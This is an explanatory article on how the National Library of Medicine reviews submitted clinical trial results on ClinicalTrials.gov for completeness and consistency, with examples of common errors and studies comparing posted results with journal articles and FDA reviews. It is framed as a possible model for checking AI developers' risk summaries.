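# Quality Control Review of Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and Whether AI Risk Summaries Could Be Reviewed the Same Way

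## Why trial results go to a public database, and who checks them

ClinicalTrials.gov is a public database of medical studies run by the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Companies and researchers register their trials there, and since September 2008 they have also published summaries of their results there. NLM staff read the submitted results and send back comments where something looks missing, unclear or inconsistent with the rest of the record, a process NLM calls quality control review. The reviewers do not judge whether the trial had a sensible design or whether the drug works.

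"Form review" here means checking that a document is complete, clear and consistent without judging whether its conclusions are correct. Developers of AI systems now publish summaries of their own assessments of severe risks, and a regulator that can't repeat those assessments might still be able to check the summaries' form. The value of such a check is hard to judge in the abstract, but the National Library of Medicine (NLM) has been doing something similar for trial results since 2008.

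### Why missing results mislead

A clinical trial assigns people to one or more treatments under a written plan, called the protocol, and measures what happens to them. Its summary results give the number of people in each group, their outcomes, and the harms they suffered. On ClinicalTrials.gov, these results go into standard tables without individual patient data, discussion, or conclusions, as NLM explains in *About the Results Database*.

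Doctors choosing between drugs rely mostly on published articles, which are not a representative sample of the trials conducted. The Congressional Research Service (2005), which briefs members of Congress, attributed this to the practices of medical journals and to sponsors' and researchers' incentives to publicize good news. Many trials with negative or inconclusive results were never made public.

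Antidepressants show how large the distortion can be. Companies give trial data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get drugs and medical devices approved, so the FDA's files contain trials that the journals lack. Erick Turner and colleagues used those files to identify 74 randomized, placebo-controlled trials of 12 approved antidepressants, then searched the literature and contacted sponsors to find the matching articles. Only 51 of the trials had published results. According to *A test for reporting bias in trial networks*, which reuses their data, the other 23 stayed unpublished because the results were negative.

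The same data appear drug by drug in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. All 12 drugs looked less effective in the FDA's data than in the published data. The drop in effect size ran from 10% for fluoxetine to 41% for nefazodone. (Effect size here is the gap between drug and placebo in how far depression scores improved, scaled by how much the scores vary between patients.)

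Every fluoxetine trial had published results, so missing trials cannot explain why the drug still looked 10% better in the journals. The more likely explanation is selective reporting within the articles. Turner's group also found that some authors had published particular analyses and left out others. So a law that forced every trial to publish some results would have solved only part of the problem. It would also have to make sponsors name their measurements in advance and report all of them.

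An internal FDA analysis (2026) found that 29.6% of the studies that very probably fall under the reporting law still have no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed companies that suppress unfavorable results, but that explanation may be too narrow. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, a systematic review, found that industry-sponsored trials did better on registration and publication than other trials, and it pointed to the administrative burden that reporting results puts on investigators outside industry.

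### What Congress required in 2007

Before 2007, ClinicalTrials.gov covered trials for serious or life-threatening conditions, though not all of those trials were registered. Sponsors decided whether their results were included, because the older provision, still in the U.S. Code, allowed the database to include results "with the consent of the sponsor". The drug industry's trade association opened its own voluntary results registry in October 2004.

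The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which became law on September 27, 2007, made this the duty of the "responsible party" for each "applicable clinical trial".

An applicable clinical trial is, roughly, either a controlled trial of an FDA-regulated drug or biological product beyond phase 1 (the earliest stage of testing in people), or a trial that compares a medical device with a control and measures health outcomes. Small feasibility studies of devices are excluded. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), usually known as the Final Rule, defines "controlled" broadly. The term covers any trial with at least one group of participants and a pre-specified outcome measure, even if the trial compares patients only with their own condition at the start.

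The responsible party is the trial's sponsor. A sponsor may hand the role to the principal investigator, the scientist in overall charge, but only if that person runs the trial, controls the data, has the right to publish the results and can meet all the reporting duties.

The responsible party must generally register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Results are due one year after the completion date, the day the last participant was examined or treated for the main outcome. A company can report later if it certifies that it is seeking FDA approval. At first, the duty to report results covered only products the FDA had approved or cleared. Congress left unapproved products to a later regulation, the Final Rule, which extended the duty to them. Data on harms were optional when the results database opened. They became compulsory in September 2009, when a fallback clause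 in the Act was due to take effect if the government had not written its own rule.

Submitters enter all this through a website, the Protocol Registration and Results System (PRS). According to the *PRS User's Guide*, a user logs in to the sponsor's account, creates a record and fills in its fields. The software checks the record automatically before submission and flags an empty required field at once. NLM's slides for a webinar, *Posting Summary Results within 30 days*, describe a two-part review in which these checks come first and a person then reads the record.

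### The four results tables

In a hypothetical trial, a company tests a new blood pressure tablet for 12 weeks, giving it to 50 people and a placebo to another 50. The results go into four kinds of table.

- Participant flow tracks people through the trial: 50 started in each group, and 46 finished on the tablet against 44 on placebo.
- Baseline characteristics describe the groups before treatment, here an average age of 58 in both and an average systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) of 152 and 151.
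- Outcome measures give the result for everything the trial set out to measure, with any statistical tests, so this table would show an average fall of 9 points on the tablet and 3 on placebo.
- Adverse events are the harms that occurred, whether or not the tablet caused them: a stroke in the placebo group counts as serious, while dizziness in 6 of the 50 people on the tablet goes under other events, because it affected more than 5% of a group.

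The Act addresses the fluoxetine problem through the outcome table. The company had to name its primary and secondary outcome measures when it registered the trial, and it now has to give values for each of them. If it registered both blood pressure and hospital admissions, it has to report both. The Final Rule added a table of deaths from any cause. It also requires a copy of the protocol and the statistical analysis plan for trials with a completion date on or after January 18, 2017, so readers can compare the plan with the report.

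### Who answers for what

The submitter is responsible for accuracy, and both the Act and the Final Rule require that the information not be "false or misleading in any particular". NLM reviews the record, and the FDA enforces the requirement. The FDA can send a notice of noncompliance and then fine the offender up to $10,000 a day until the violation ends, according to *FDA nudges sponsors researchers to publish trial results*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation. Federal health agencies must withhold remaining grant money from a grantee who has not reported. NIH must also mark the public record of an offending trial. The Act prescribes the wording for a false submission, which begins "The entry for this clinical trial was found to be false or misleading".

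The blood pressure trial shows why NLM does not answer for accuracy itself. If the outcome table listed 60 people on the tablet, even a reviewer who knew nothing about blood pressure would spot the error, because only 50 people started. But suppose the company entered a fall of 9 points when its data gave a fall of 6. The tables would still agree with each other, and the reviewer would have no reason to query the number, having only summary figures and no patient data.

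NLM's review is meant to catch apparent errors, deficiencies and inconsistencies in submitted results. It "does not assess the appropriateness of the scientific design and analytic approach", according to *Results Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018), NLM's guide for submitters. The guide also warns that posting "does not necessarily mean that the information complies with" the 2007 Act or the Final Rule, and that NLM "cannot ensure that the information is 'truthful and non-misleading'" in the sense of the regulations.

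Under the Final Rule, a submitter who has complied with the review process cannot use that as a defense if the government later brings a case. A listing on the site also does not reflect endorsement by NIH, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin (2020).

### The 30-day limit and the pilot project

Two provisions of the Act pull against each other, and much of the later history of the review comes from that.

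NIH must post the results of an applicable clinical trial "not later than 30 days after such submission". The clause contains no exception for a record that a reviewer has sent back. It does apply to information "submitted in accordance with this paragraph", so one could perhaps argue that a faulty record does not qualify until the submitter has corrected it. The matching clause in the Final Rule drops those words and counts 30 calendar days from the date of submission, with an exception for results that the submitter was not required to send. Thirty days leaves little time to exchange comments and corrections, since the Final Rule allows the submitter 25 days to answer a single set of comments on results.

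Until the end of 2019, NLM generally posted results only after finishing its review, as the 2018 criteria describe. Since January 1, 2020, it has posted results within 30 days for applicable clinical trials that meet certain conditions, whether or not the review is finished. Results for other trials still wait until the submitter has addressed the reviewer's main comments.

In the other provision, Congress told NIH and the FDA to run a pilot quality control project until the new regulations took effect. The project was to determine "the optimal method of verification", to help ensure that submitted results were not promotional, false or misleading. The government was to "verify the accuracy" of submissions against public documents, including the FDA's approval papers, its summaries for advisory committees, and journal articles about the results, as well as any other information it had on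 the trial.

That goes well beyond form review. It is close to what Turner and colleagues did when they compared published claims about antidepressants with the FDA's files. Such a check could catch the company that typed 9 instead of 6, if the FDA held the trial's data. But it would take far more work per record than checking four tables for consistency, and it wouldn't help with a trial that had no records elsewhere. The Act authorized $10 million a year for the registry and results database combined.

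The Act called for later regulations to set up lasting quality control procedures "considering the experience under the pilot", and it expressly allowed checking representative samples instead of every record. The quality control provision of the 2016 Final Rule let NIH notify submitters of "apparent errors, deficiencies, and/or inconsistencies" in what they had sent. This doesn't cover a false number in a record that otherwise looks complete and consistent, because the error isn't apparent.

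## How the review was built, 2008 to 2014

The results database opened in September 2008, and NLM's staff were not sure at first that a reviewer would have much to do. Zarin, Williams and colleagues (2013), who ran the site, recall in *ClinicalTrials.gov and Related Projects* that they did not expect to be able to spot wrong numbers without an independent source for comparison. But some of the numbers in the first submissions were plainly impossible.

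NLM collected anonymized examples in *Common Errors* (2009), a set of slides for submitters. One trial reported that its participants slept an average of 823 hours per day. Another listed 229 people enrolled in one part of its record and 431 in another part. A drug trial gave its main result as "6", in weeks, for an outcome called "Pharmacokinetics" (how a drug moves through the body). NLM marked this entry "Not informative".

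All of this happened under the older rule, so results stayed off the public site until the submitter had dealt with the important faults.

### Dropping the typos

By January 2009 NLM had a draft list of checks, *Quality Assurance/Quality Control Review* (2009). Each submission went through a general review, and those that passed went on to a detailed one. The detailed list covered both serious faults, such as a mismatch between the number of people who started the trial and the enrollment figure, and trivial ones, such as spelling mistakes. In the early stages two reviewers evaluated every new submission and commented even on typos.

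NLM revised the criteria that September. The new version, *Review of Results Submissions* (2009), does not mention two levels. The review now focused on whether a reader of the medical literature who didn't know the study could understand the data. It also checked more parts of the record against each other. The number of people in an outcome analysis had to agree with the participant flow table, and a stated difference between two groups had to agree with the groups' own figures. NLM loosened some other rules. The January draft set absolute limits on the counts at each step of a trial, while the September version qualified them with "in general" and allowed for exceptions.

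The workload explains some of this. *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2011) reports about 30 new and 80 revised results submissions a week in September 2010, so NLM had already seen most of the records it received. In 2012 reviewers processed 265 records a week. NLM could not keep two reviewers on each record at that rate, so one became the norm, with a second on request for complicated trials. Reviewers concentrated on faults that would stop a general reader from understanding the data. Heather Dobbins, the site's lead results analyst, later told a conference that the aim was to check that data generally made sense, not that they were "of the highest quality possible", according to the trade publication In Vivo.

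To find reviewers for the results, NLM first tried to retrain the senior staff who checked trial registrations, but found that they lacked the background. It then tried part-timers from an academic medical center, who understood trials very well but struggled to learn the data-entry system in enough depth. NLM finally settled on full-time, on-site reviewers with advanced training in epidemiology, biostatistics or a similar field. They did not specialize by disease, so the same person might review both cancer and heart trials.

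With one reviewer per record, two reviewers could easily apply the same criterion differently. NLM wrote down standard procedures and held weekly meetings, and two senior staff members rechecked a random sample of each reviewer's work every month. It also assigned each resubmitted record to a reviewer at random, so that reviewers would see one another's comments. Random assignment was probably harder on submitters, since a new reviewer could find a fault that the previous one had missed.

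### Fields, rules and readers

A results submission goes through three layers of checking: structured data elements, automated checks and manual review. Dobbins, Cox and colleagues, all NLM staff or contractors, list these layers in *Characterizing Major Issues in ClinicalTrials.gov Results Submissions*.

The structured fields restrict what the submitter can enter. Some accept only a number, and others only a choice from a list. NLM explained in *Helpful Hints* (2008) that the columns of each table start out as the trial's treatment groups, copied from its registration. If the company with the blood pressure tablet enters 50 people who started on the tablet and 46 who finished, the software calculates that 4 did not finish. If the company enters an average for a baseline measure, it must also report how widely the individual values spread around that average.

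The outcome measures also carry over from the registration, which makes it harder to omit one unnoticed. But the company can edit their titles, descriptions and time frames when it enters its results. A public archive keeps earlier versions of each record, so outsiders can compare them and see what changed.

A structured form can require an answer without ensuring that the answer is good. Miron, Gonçalves and Musen (2020), in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 302,091 trial records. Every date, whole number and yes-or-no field held the right type of value, but outcome measures, which submitters describe in their own words, were among the parts often missing or too vague.

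Automated rules then compare fields with one another before the company can submit. In 2013 the software had three kinds of message:

- An Error blocks submission. One appears if more people finish a stage of the trial than started it.
- A Warning appears when the company has left out something that the 2007 Act requires or may require.
- A Note points to an entry that looks odd but may be fine.

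Warnings and Notes don't block submission of the record. NLM makes a rule an Error only if it holds for every trial, because even one exception in a thousand records would cause trouble for submitters and staff. This excludes many sensible rules, such as one requiring that no outcome table count more units than there were people in the trial. A surgeon who replaces both hips in some patients may want to count hips, and NLM changed the outcome table to allow that. NLM also worried that submitters would tire of too many messages and ignore them all.

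A record without Errors goes to a reviewer. The software can check that 823 is a number, but a person has to notice that it is impossible as a value for "average hours per day". The reviewer also rereads the registration part of the record, since many faults show only when the plan is compared with the results.

### What a reviewer checks in each table

The counts in the participant flow table have to describe something that could have happened to real people. *Common Errors* includes a trial in which 299 people started on a drug, 280 received the first dose and 295 completed the study. In another, 291 people finished the first period on placebo and 298 began the second. The criteria do not require such figures to match. People can join a trial partway through, and the submitter may explain the gap instead of changing the number.

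NLM staff looked through 100 published articles on randomized trials and found that age and gender were the only characteristics all of them reported, so the baseline table requires only those two. Submitters can add anything else that matters to the trial, and many of the additions are rating scales. One cancer trial listed "GOG Performance Status" with 48 people at 0, 27 at 1 and 4 at 2. A reader couldn't tell whether 0 was good or bad, or whether the scale stopped at 2. The corrected version spelled out "Gynecological Oncology Group" and labeled the scores from 0 (fully active) to 4 (completely disabled). It also added rows for 3 and 4, with zero people in each, to show the full range.

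Zeros entered as placeholders are another problem. One record listed average resting heart rates of 72.3 and 71.9 beats per minute for its two groups, and 0 for both groups combined. Submitters do this when they can't work out the data entry system or don't have the data available, according to *Major Issue*, guidance from CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Its standard comment for such entries is that the numbers "appear to be nonmeaningful placeholders".

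The outcome tables take the most reading, because the title, description, unit and data all have to fit together. The 823 hours of sleep may have been minutes, which would be nearly 14 hours a day and could be right for babies. The reviewer couldn't tell and had to ask. Zarin and colleagues' 2011 article has an outcome called "time to disease progression" with results of 42 and 21 participants, when they should be in days or months. CU Anschutz's *Inconsistent Outcome Measure Data* describes a table that was labeled as the change in body mass index over six weeks but apparently gave the index itself.

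Some of this trouble starts at registration. Zarin and colleagues say a complete outcome measure names the domain (anxiety), the instrument (the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale), the figure for each person (change from baseline) and how those figures are combined (the share of people whose score fell by at least half). They read the first primary outcome of 100 randomly chosen registered trials, and in 36 the sponsor had named only the domain. A company can register "anxiety" without deciding the rest, but it has to decide before it can build a results table.

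Each statistical analysis is listed under an outcome and has to agree with it. One trial sorted 96 people into five categories of response, from "complete response" to "unevaluable", then reported an overall response rate of 0.21. The 2 complete and 18 partial responses add up to 20 out of 96, or 21%, so the figure was probably correct. NLM still wanted an explanation in the record of which categories counted as a response.

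Careful readers also miss things. A slide in *Common Errors* shows a trial in which 50 of the 175 people on one dose had ADHD, with the percentage given as 0.257. NLM's note asks whether this means 0.257% or 25.7%. But 50 out of 175 is 28.6%, so neither reading fits, and the note doesn't mention it. (NLM had anonymized the data, which may have introduced the mismatch.)

For adverse events, the number of people at risk has to agree with the participant flow table, and the same event should not appear under both serious and other events. If the blood pressure company listed its one stroke in both places, a reader might count two. If two entries describe different events, the submitter can keep both by adding words that distinguish them.

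One criterion applies to the whole results section. The September 2009 version barred submitters from writing results or conclusions as prose, so a reviewer would send back a description field that read "The tablet was effective and well tolerated". By 2018 NLM had narrowed the rule, and *Results Quality Control Review Criteria* disallows written results or conclusions when they are "the only means of reporting data".

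### Comments, corrections and resubmission

A reviewer who finds a fault writes a comment and marks it as a major or advisory issue. The submitter must correct or address every major issue, such as an impossible count, before the review can end. Advisory issues are suggestions for a clearer record, and the submitter may ignore them. A spelling mistake is usually advisory, and so is a request to write "participants" instead of "patients". CU Anschutz's *Major vs. Advisory Quality Control Comments* (2021) shows that researchers see major comments in red and advisory ones in yellow.

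A company that disagrees with a comment, or whose trial really was unusual, can "address" the comment by adding an explanation and leaving the number unchanged. The reviewer then has to decide whether the explanation is valid, which takes more judgment than comparing two counts.

At first NLM sent its comments by email with a PDF attached. From 2009 reviewers could write them in the record, next to the entry in question, and the system notified the submitter by email. The submitter made the changes and released the record again. The automated rules then ran again, and a reviewer, quite possibly a different one, read the new version. If major issues remained, the record went back for another round. Each round was one review cycle, and the last ended in acceptance. NLM sometimes found a problem later and asked for changes to results that were already public.

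Most records needed more than one cycle. In 2012 only about 36% of results submissions were fit to post the first time, according to Zarin and colleagues' 2013 report. NLM generally processed a results record within 30 days, but that could mean returning it with comments rather than posting it.

NLM tried to reduce the returns by teaching submitters what reviewers wanted. A two-page checklist, *Read This Before Submitting Results Data!* (2011), opened with the warning that "Serious errors of logic are occurring". Staff also held about 15 teleconferences a month on difficult records. Universities had more trouble than companies, which tend to have one central office for this work, so in 2011 NLM began training people who could then train their colleagues. By 2013 it had trained 51 people from 33 institutions.

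### Three faults in one table

Suppose the blood pressure company also measured well-being with a questionnaire, before treatment and after 12 weeks. As before, 50 people started in each group, and 46 finished on the tablet against 44 on placebo. The company leaves the description field blank and submits this table. (The figure after ± is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.)

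| Change from baseline in well-being at 12 weeks | Tablet | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 46 | 54 |
| Mean change ± standard deviation (unit: participants) | 6.2 ± 3.1 | 4.1 ± 2.9 |

A reviewer might return it with three comments:

- Major issue: The unit of measure is "participants", but the data appear to be average scores. Please correct the unit or the data.
- Major issue: The record does not identify the scale. Please give its full name and its lowest and highest possible scores, and state whether a higher score is better or worse.
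- Major issue: The table includes 54 participants in the placebo group, but only 50 started the study in that group. Please correct or explain the difference.

The company corrects the unit and the count, names the scale, and fills in the description: "Scores range from 0 (worst) to 40 (best). The analysis includes participants who completed 12 weeks of treatment."

| Change from baseline in Daily Well-Being Scale score at 12 weeks | Tablet | Placebo |
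|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 46 | 44 |
| Mean change ± standard deviation (unit: units on a scale) | 6.2 ± 3.1 | 4.1 ± 2.9 |

A reader who doesn't know the trial can now see that well-being improved in both groups, by about 2 points more in the tablet group. The reviewer accepted 44 because it matches the number of participants who finished, but never learned how 54 got into the table.

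Suppose someone at the company had swapped two digits and typed 1.4 instead of 4.1 for the placebo group. The tablet's advantage would grow from 2.1 points to 4.8. The record would still pass, just as the mistyped fall in blood pressure would, because 1.4 is a possible change on a 40-point scale, the unit fits and the counts agree. In an example from Zarin and colleagues, a reviewer will catch an average age of 624 years, but 62.4 "may or may not be the true mean age".

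A reviewer might still catch the error if the company had also reported a statistical analysis of the difference between the groups. If the company had taken that difference from its original data, the record would show 2.1 under figures that differ by 4.8, and a reviewer applying the September 2009 criteria should notice. If it had calculated the difference from the mistyped figure, it would have entered 4.8 and the record would be consistent. Consistency checks are good at finding a mistake made in one place but poor at finding one carried through the rest of the record, and a company that wanted to deceive would make sure its false figures agreed.

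### Why the record has no conclusions

Suppose the company wanted to add the sentence "The tablet improves well-being" under the corrected table. To judge whether this was true, a reviewer would need to know whether 2 points out of 40 makes any difference to a patient's life, whether 12 weeks is long enough, and whether the 10 people who dropped out would have changed the result. Specialists argue about questions like these for years. Under the September 2009 criteria, the reviewer didn't have to answer them, because the sentence had to be removed whether or not it was true, and the numbers could stay.

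The choice to use tables was partly Congress's, since the Act called for basic results in tables with little or no narrative and left the question of written summaries, technical or non-technical, to later regulation. According to the 2011 article, NLM also made "minimizing potentially subjective narrative text" one of the database's objectives. With tables, NLM could also use the same reviewers for every disease.

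The wording of a table can also imply a conclusion, so NLM asked for neutral titles, such as "treatment response" instead of "improvement". A title such as "Decrease in blood pressure" gives away the result before the reader has seen any numbers.

NLM intended the database to complement journal articles, which would supply the background and interpretation. But when Zarin and colleagues searched for articles on 150 trials with posted results, more than a year after drawing the sample, they found them for only 78. For many of the other 72, the posted tables may have been the only public account of the results. NLM's reviewers checked whether a reader of the medical literature could follow those tables, but about 40% of the site's visitors surveyed in late 2012 were patients or their relatives and friends.

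Results reported without prose can still depend on judgment. One trial in *Common Errors* listed its main outcome as "Nausea", with the unit "Improved" and the figures 40 and 70. The revised record defined "improved" as a gain of more than 3 points on a scale from 1 (severe) to 10 (none). By that definition, 40 of 100 people improved on placebo and 70 of 100 on the drug. A cutoff of 2 or 5 points might have produced a much smaller gap. The review made the company state its cutoff, but did not assess whether 3 points was sensible or whether the company had chosen it after seeing the scores.

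## What reviewers caught and what they could not see

In the summer of 2015, NLM still didn't publish results until the submitter had dealt with every major issue reviewers raised. Dobbins and colleagues looked at all 358 first-time results submissions from July 19 to August 15 that year. Of these, 240 (67%) had at least one major issue.

A second reviewer then went through 215 of the submissions and sorted the major issues into categories based on the review criteria. This gave 471 occurrences in 37 categories, and just 12 of the categories covered 398 of them, or 85%. The five commonest faults were:

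- an invalid or inconsistent unit of measure, in 86 submissions (40%)
- too little information about a rating scale, in 55 (26%)
- internal inconsistency, in 52 (24%)
- results or conclusions written as prose, in 47 (22%)
- an unclear baseline or outcome measure, in 44 (20%)

Bad units, unexplained scales and unclear measures make up 185 of the 471 occurrences. These are faults in how the submitter labeled a number, and the number may still be correct. But a reader can't interpret an average score of 6.2 on an unnamed scale. The figure for prose is surprising, because NLM had barred written results and conclusions almost six years earlier.

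Industry submissions had an average of 1.9 kinds of major issue, and other submissions had 2.5. This gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.4), so many industry submissions had more kinds of major issue than many of the others.

The 215 submissions were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to get rather than at random. The second reviewer worked after the first and not independently, which probably increased their agreement. All five authors worked for ClinicalTrials.gov, so they were describing their own office's work. They counted each category only once per submission, so a record with ten unexplained scales added one to the total. It is unclear whether the 215 came from all 358 submissions or only from the 240 with major issues. If only from the 240, unit faults affected about 27% of first submissions, not 40%.

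The study also can't show what reviewers missed. A fault appears in the count only if one of the two reviewers noticed it.

### A response rate of 121%

In March 2018 a sponsor submitted results for the percentage of participants who met a response criterion. The sponsor labeled the figures as percentages of participants in both the description and the unit of measure, but they were 121%, 133% and 111%. NLM sent the record back. In *Pharma Told To Get It Right First Time On Clinical Trial Data* (In Vivo), Heather Dobbins described the case as the kind of major issue the criteria "are designed to catch".

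As with the 823 hours of sleep, the reviewer could see that the figures were wrong, but only the sponsor could find out what they should have been. They might have been numbers of people, in which case the sponsor just had to change the unit. They might also have been counts of responses in a trial where one person could respond more than once, or miscalculations.

In another case, the sponsor reported a change in sleep time and explained that it was giving the data in minutes, "since predicting hourly data in decimals is tedious", but listed the unit as hours. This made the average change 87 hours per night.

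In June 2018, a company reported average scores of 29.9, 30.2 and 30.9 on a depression scale that it described as running from 1 (normal) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). NLM returned the record and asked for more information about the scale. In August, the company sent a much longer description that changed the range to 0 to 6 but kept the same averages, which were still far above the maximum. NLM rejected it again. One plausible explanation is that 0 to 6 was the range for a single question and the averages were totals over several questions, but the company hadn't written that.

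### Giving companies their own error figures

From 2017, NLM gave individual companies figures on the faults in their submissions. Dobbins told In Vivo that the database was by then mature enough to compare how companies were doing, and that fewer faulty submissions would save work for both sides. NLM also compiled a general list of the most common faults in first submissions between January 2017 and April 2018, which looks much like the list from 2015. Missing scale information came first, followed by units that did not match the measure's title or description. The list also included participant numbers that changed through the record without explanation and data that the sponsor had not broken down by treatment group.

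At a meeting with NIH in May 2018, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) learned that only 28.9% of its 470 results submissions from January 2017 to April 2018 had passed on the first attempt. Smita Shukla, its director of data sharing, said the staff were "really taken aback". GSK had been submitting results for almost ten years without paying particular attention to first-time acceptance. After the meeting, its data-sharing staff reported to senior management every quarter, and the company set a target of 80% for 2019. Of the 75 submissions that NLM reviewed between May 15 and September 5, 2018, 61% passed on the first attempt.

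That is a large improvement in a few months, and the timing suggests that the figures contributed to it. But this is one company's account of its own performance, with no comparison company and a fairly small second sample. NLM also published revised review criteria in June 2018, midway through the period. GSK had also begun asking NLM for advice before submitting, so some of the reviewing may have happened earlier. Across all companies, Dobbins said only that there had been some improvement.

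Companies often failed to act on comments about a particular record. According to In Vivo, more than 80% of previously rejected records had to be rejected again because the submitter had not addressed the earlier comments. This is hard to reconcile with GSK's figures, since 63.5% of its records passed at the second attempt. The 80% may instead be the share of twice-rejected records that failed for the same reasons as before. Dobbins said she didn't understand why companies didn't act on the comments. In June 2018, NLM added an alert to the submission system for companies that resubmit a record without changing the section where a reviewer had found major errors.

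A higher acceptance rate means the company has learned to write records that reviewers accept. For units and scales, that is almost the same as writing clearer records, but a higher rate doesn't show that the numbers are more accurate.

### Complete, consistent and true

The reason is that a record can have three different properties, and a reviewer who sees only the record can check two of them.

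A record is complete if it contains everything the rules require. It is consistent if all its parts could be right at the same time. It is true if its figures match what happened to the people in the trial. If the blood pressure company typed a fall of 9 points when its data showed 6, its record would be complete and consistent but false.

If a record contradicts itself, at least one statement in it is wrong or needs an explanation. So a reviewer who sends back a response rate of 121% has caught a false statement without looking at any evidence from the trial. But the absence of contradictions is little proof that a record is true, because many different sets of numbers would be consistent and only one matches what happened.

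To test whether a record is true, someone has to compare it with something outside it. In the well-being example, someone typed 1.4 instead of 4.1. A journal article about the trial, probably written by someone else from the original analysis, would give 4.1, and anyone who compared the two would see the difference. The comparison works because the typing mistake was made after the analysis on which both documents are based.

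If the mistake happened earlier, the article might not help. If a statistician accidentally left some patients out of the analysis, the resulting figure would be wrong, and both the company's record and its article would contain it. A checker would need the individual patients' data and would have to redo the analysis to find that mistake. And if a clinic wrote down the wrong blood pressures, even a correct analysis would give a wrong answer.

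### Posted results against journal articles

Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues in Paris made one of the early comparisons with journals in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2013). They searched the site in March 2012 and found 1,592 completed randomized drug trials in phase 3 or 4, the large late-stage trials that companies run shortly before or after a drug's approval. They drew 600 at random and looked for matching articles. Of the 594 eligible trials, 297 had no article. They also excluded trials with only one group or with four or more, and articles they could not obtain or read, which left 202 trials with both posted and published results. NLM had posted all of these records under the older rule, after finishing its review.

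Two people extracted the data from each source. The team counted a part of the results as complete if it had the numbers needed for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. For example, participant flow had to include the numbers of people assigned to each group, lost during the trial and included in the analysis.

| Part of the results | Complete on ClinicalTrials.gov | Complete in the article |
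|---|---|---|
| Participant flow | 64% | 48% |
| Main outcome | 79% | 69% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |

The posted results did better in every row, most clearly on serious harms. But the articles more often reported some items that the site's tables did not elicit. The number of people assessed for eligibility appeared in 131 of the 202 articles but only 2 of the records. For outcomes with two possible results, such as responding or not, 66% of articles gave the number of people with the outcome, compared with 55% of records, because submitters often entered only a percentage.

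Completeness also depends on who sets the standard. Under Riveros and colleagues' definition, a record could count as complete for adverse events even if it listed only the more common ones, which US law allows. Only 13% of records and 5% of articles listed every adverse event in each group.

Riveros and colleagues thought the standard tables and the staff review might both have helped. Their study couldn't separate the two effects because every record had both. Measuring how much the reviewers contributed would require a comparison with unreviewed records.

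This was mainly a test of completeness, but the team also compared the figures for the main outcome where possible. It couldn't do so for 96 of the 202 trials, usually because one or both sources left out a number or presented it differently. In 31 trials whose main outcome had two possible results, both sources gave the number of events, and the numbers matched in 27. That is encouraging, but 31 trials is a small sample, and matching numbers in an article and a record may both come from the same faulty analysis.

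### When the two sources disagree

Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, checked whether the two sources agreed for 94 phase 3 trials, 89 of them funded by companies. Leading medical journals had published the trials' main results between January 2016 and June 2017, so most of the posted records had probably gone through the older process too.

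Of the trials, 74% had at least one discrepancy, but this figure counts as discrepancies items that the researchers could not compare, for example when one source gave average age and the other gave the number of people in each age band. For the main measure of whether the treatment worked, the two sources agreed in 70 of the 94 trials, disagreed in 20 and could not be compared in 4. In 19 of the 20 disagreements, the sources gave different results for the same measure, and in the other they gave different measures.

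Agreement was worse for harms. Leading journals and the public record both reported serious adverse events for 93 trials. The two reports agreed for only 41 of those trials and disagreed for 24, while the other 28 were reported in formats too different to compare.

Many of the differences were small, and a difference doesn't necessarily mean that either source is wrong. Talebi and colleagues suggest that an article may cover a slightly different set of patients, or may have come out before the last observations were in. In other cases, researchers may have refined their analysis without updating the record. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask what happened, but often neither document contains the answer. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, a more recent comparison, raises the same problem for people who write treatment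 guidelines, who may not know which source to treat as authoritative when the two differ.

We cannot assume that the journal is usually right. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It found some discrepancy between record and article in 39.1% of the records that could be analyzed. Five serious adverse events appeared in the records but in none of the articles about the results.

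The record can also give a lower count than the article. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* compares the records of 45 trials in hay fever and related conditions with their published articles. It found at least one inconsistency in how harms were reported for 43 of the articles. All the posted records included adverse events, while only 21 articles reported them fully. But in 5 trials the two sources disagreed on how many people had dropped out because of an adverse event, and in 4 of those the article gave the higher number.

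### Posted results against the FDA's reviews

The FDA's own reviews of new drugs are a better standard for checking trial records than journal articles are. Steven Woloshin, a professor of medicine at Dartmouth, explained why in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Comparing ClinicalTrials.gov and FDA review for accuracy and completeness*. Unlike journal editors, the FDA has the data on individual participants. Its staff can see every trial and every outcome, and redo the analysis as they see fit. They can therefore find a company's calculation error that would appear in both the record and the article.

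Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz, also at Dartmouth, worked with NLM staff to compare posted results with these reviews, which the FDA publishes on Drugs@FDA. *ClinicalTrials.gov and Drugs@FDA* (2016) covered 100 randomized trials that supported drug approvals from January 2013 to July 2014, for 32 drugs from 24 companies. The results were on ClinicalTrials.gov by March 2015, so NLM had posted them under the older rule. Two people extracted the data and a third verified it.

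The trials had 137 primary outcomes, the main things a trial sets out to measure. The FDA's reviews had corresponding data for 134 of them. The definitions agreed for 130 and the results for 107, or 78% of all 137. Most of the differences in results were below 10%. That would include a company reporting a 9-point drop where the FDA had 8.5, but not one typing 9 instead of 6.

The other results were much harder to check. The FDA's reviews gave results for only 367 of the trials' 1,927 secondary outcomes. The researchers could compare serious adverse events in only 14 of the 96 trials that had one in either source, and the two sources gave different numbers of people affected in 7 of those. They could compare deaths in 25 of the 62 trials that had one in either source, and the sources differed in 17.

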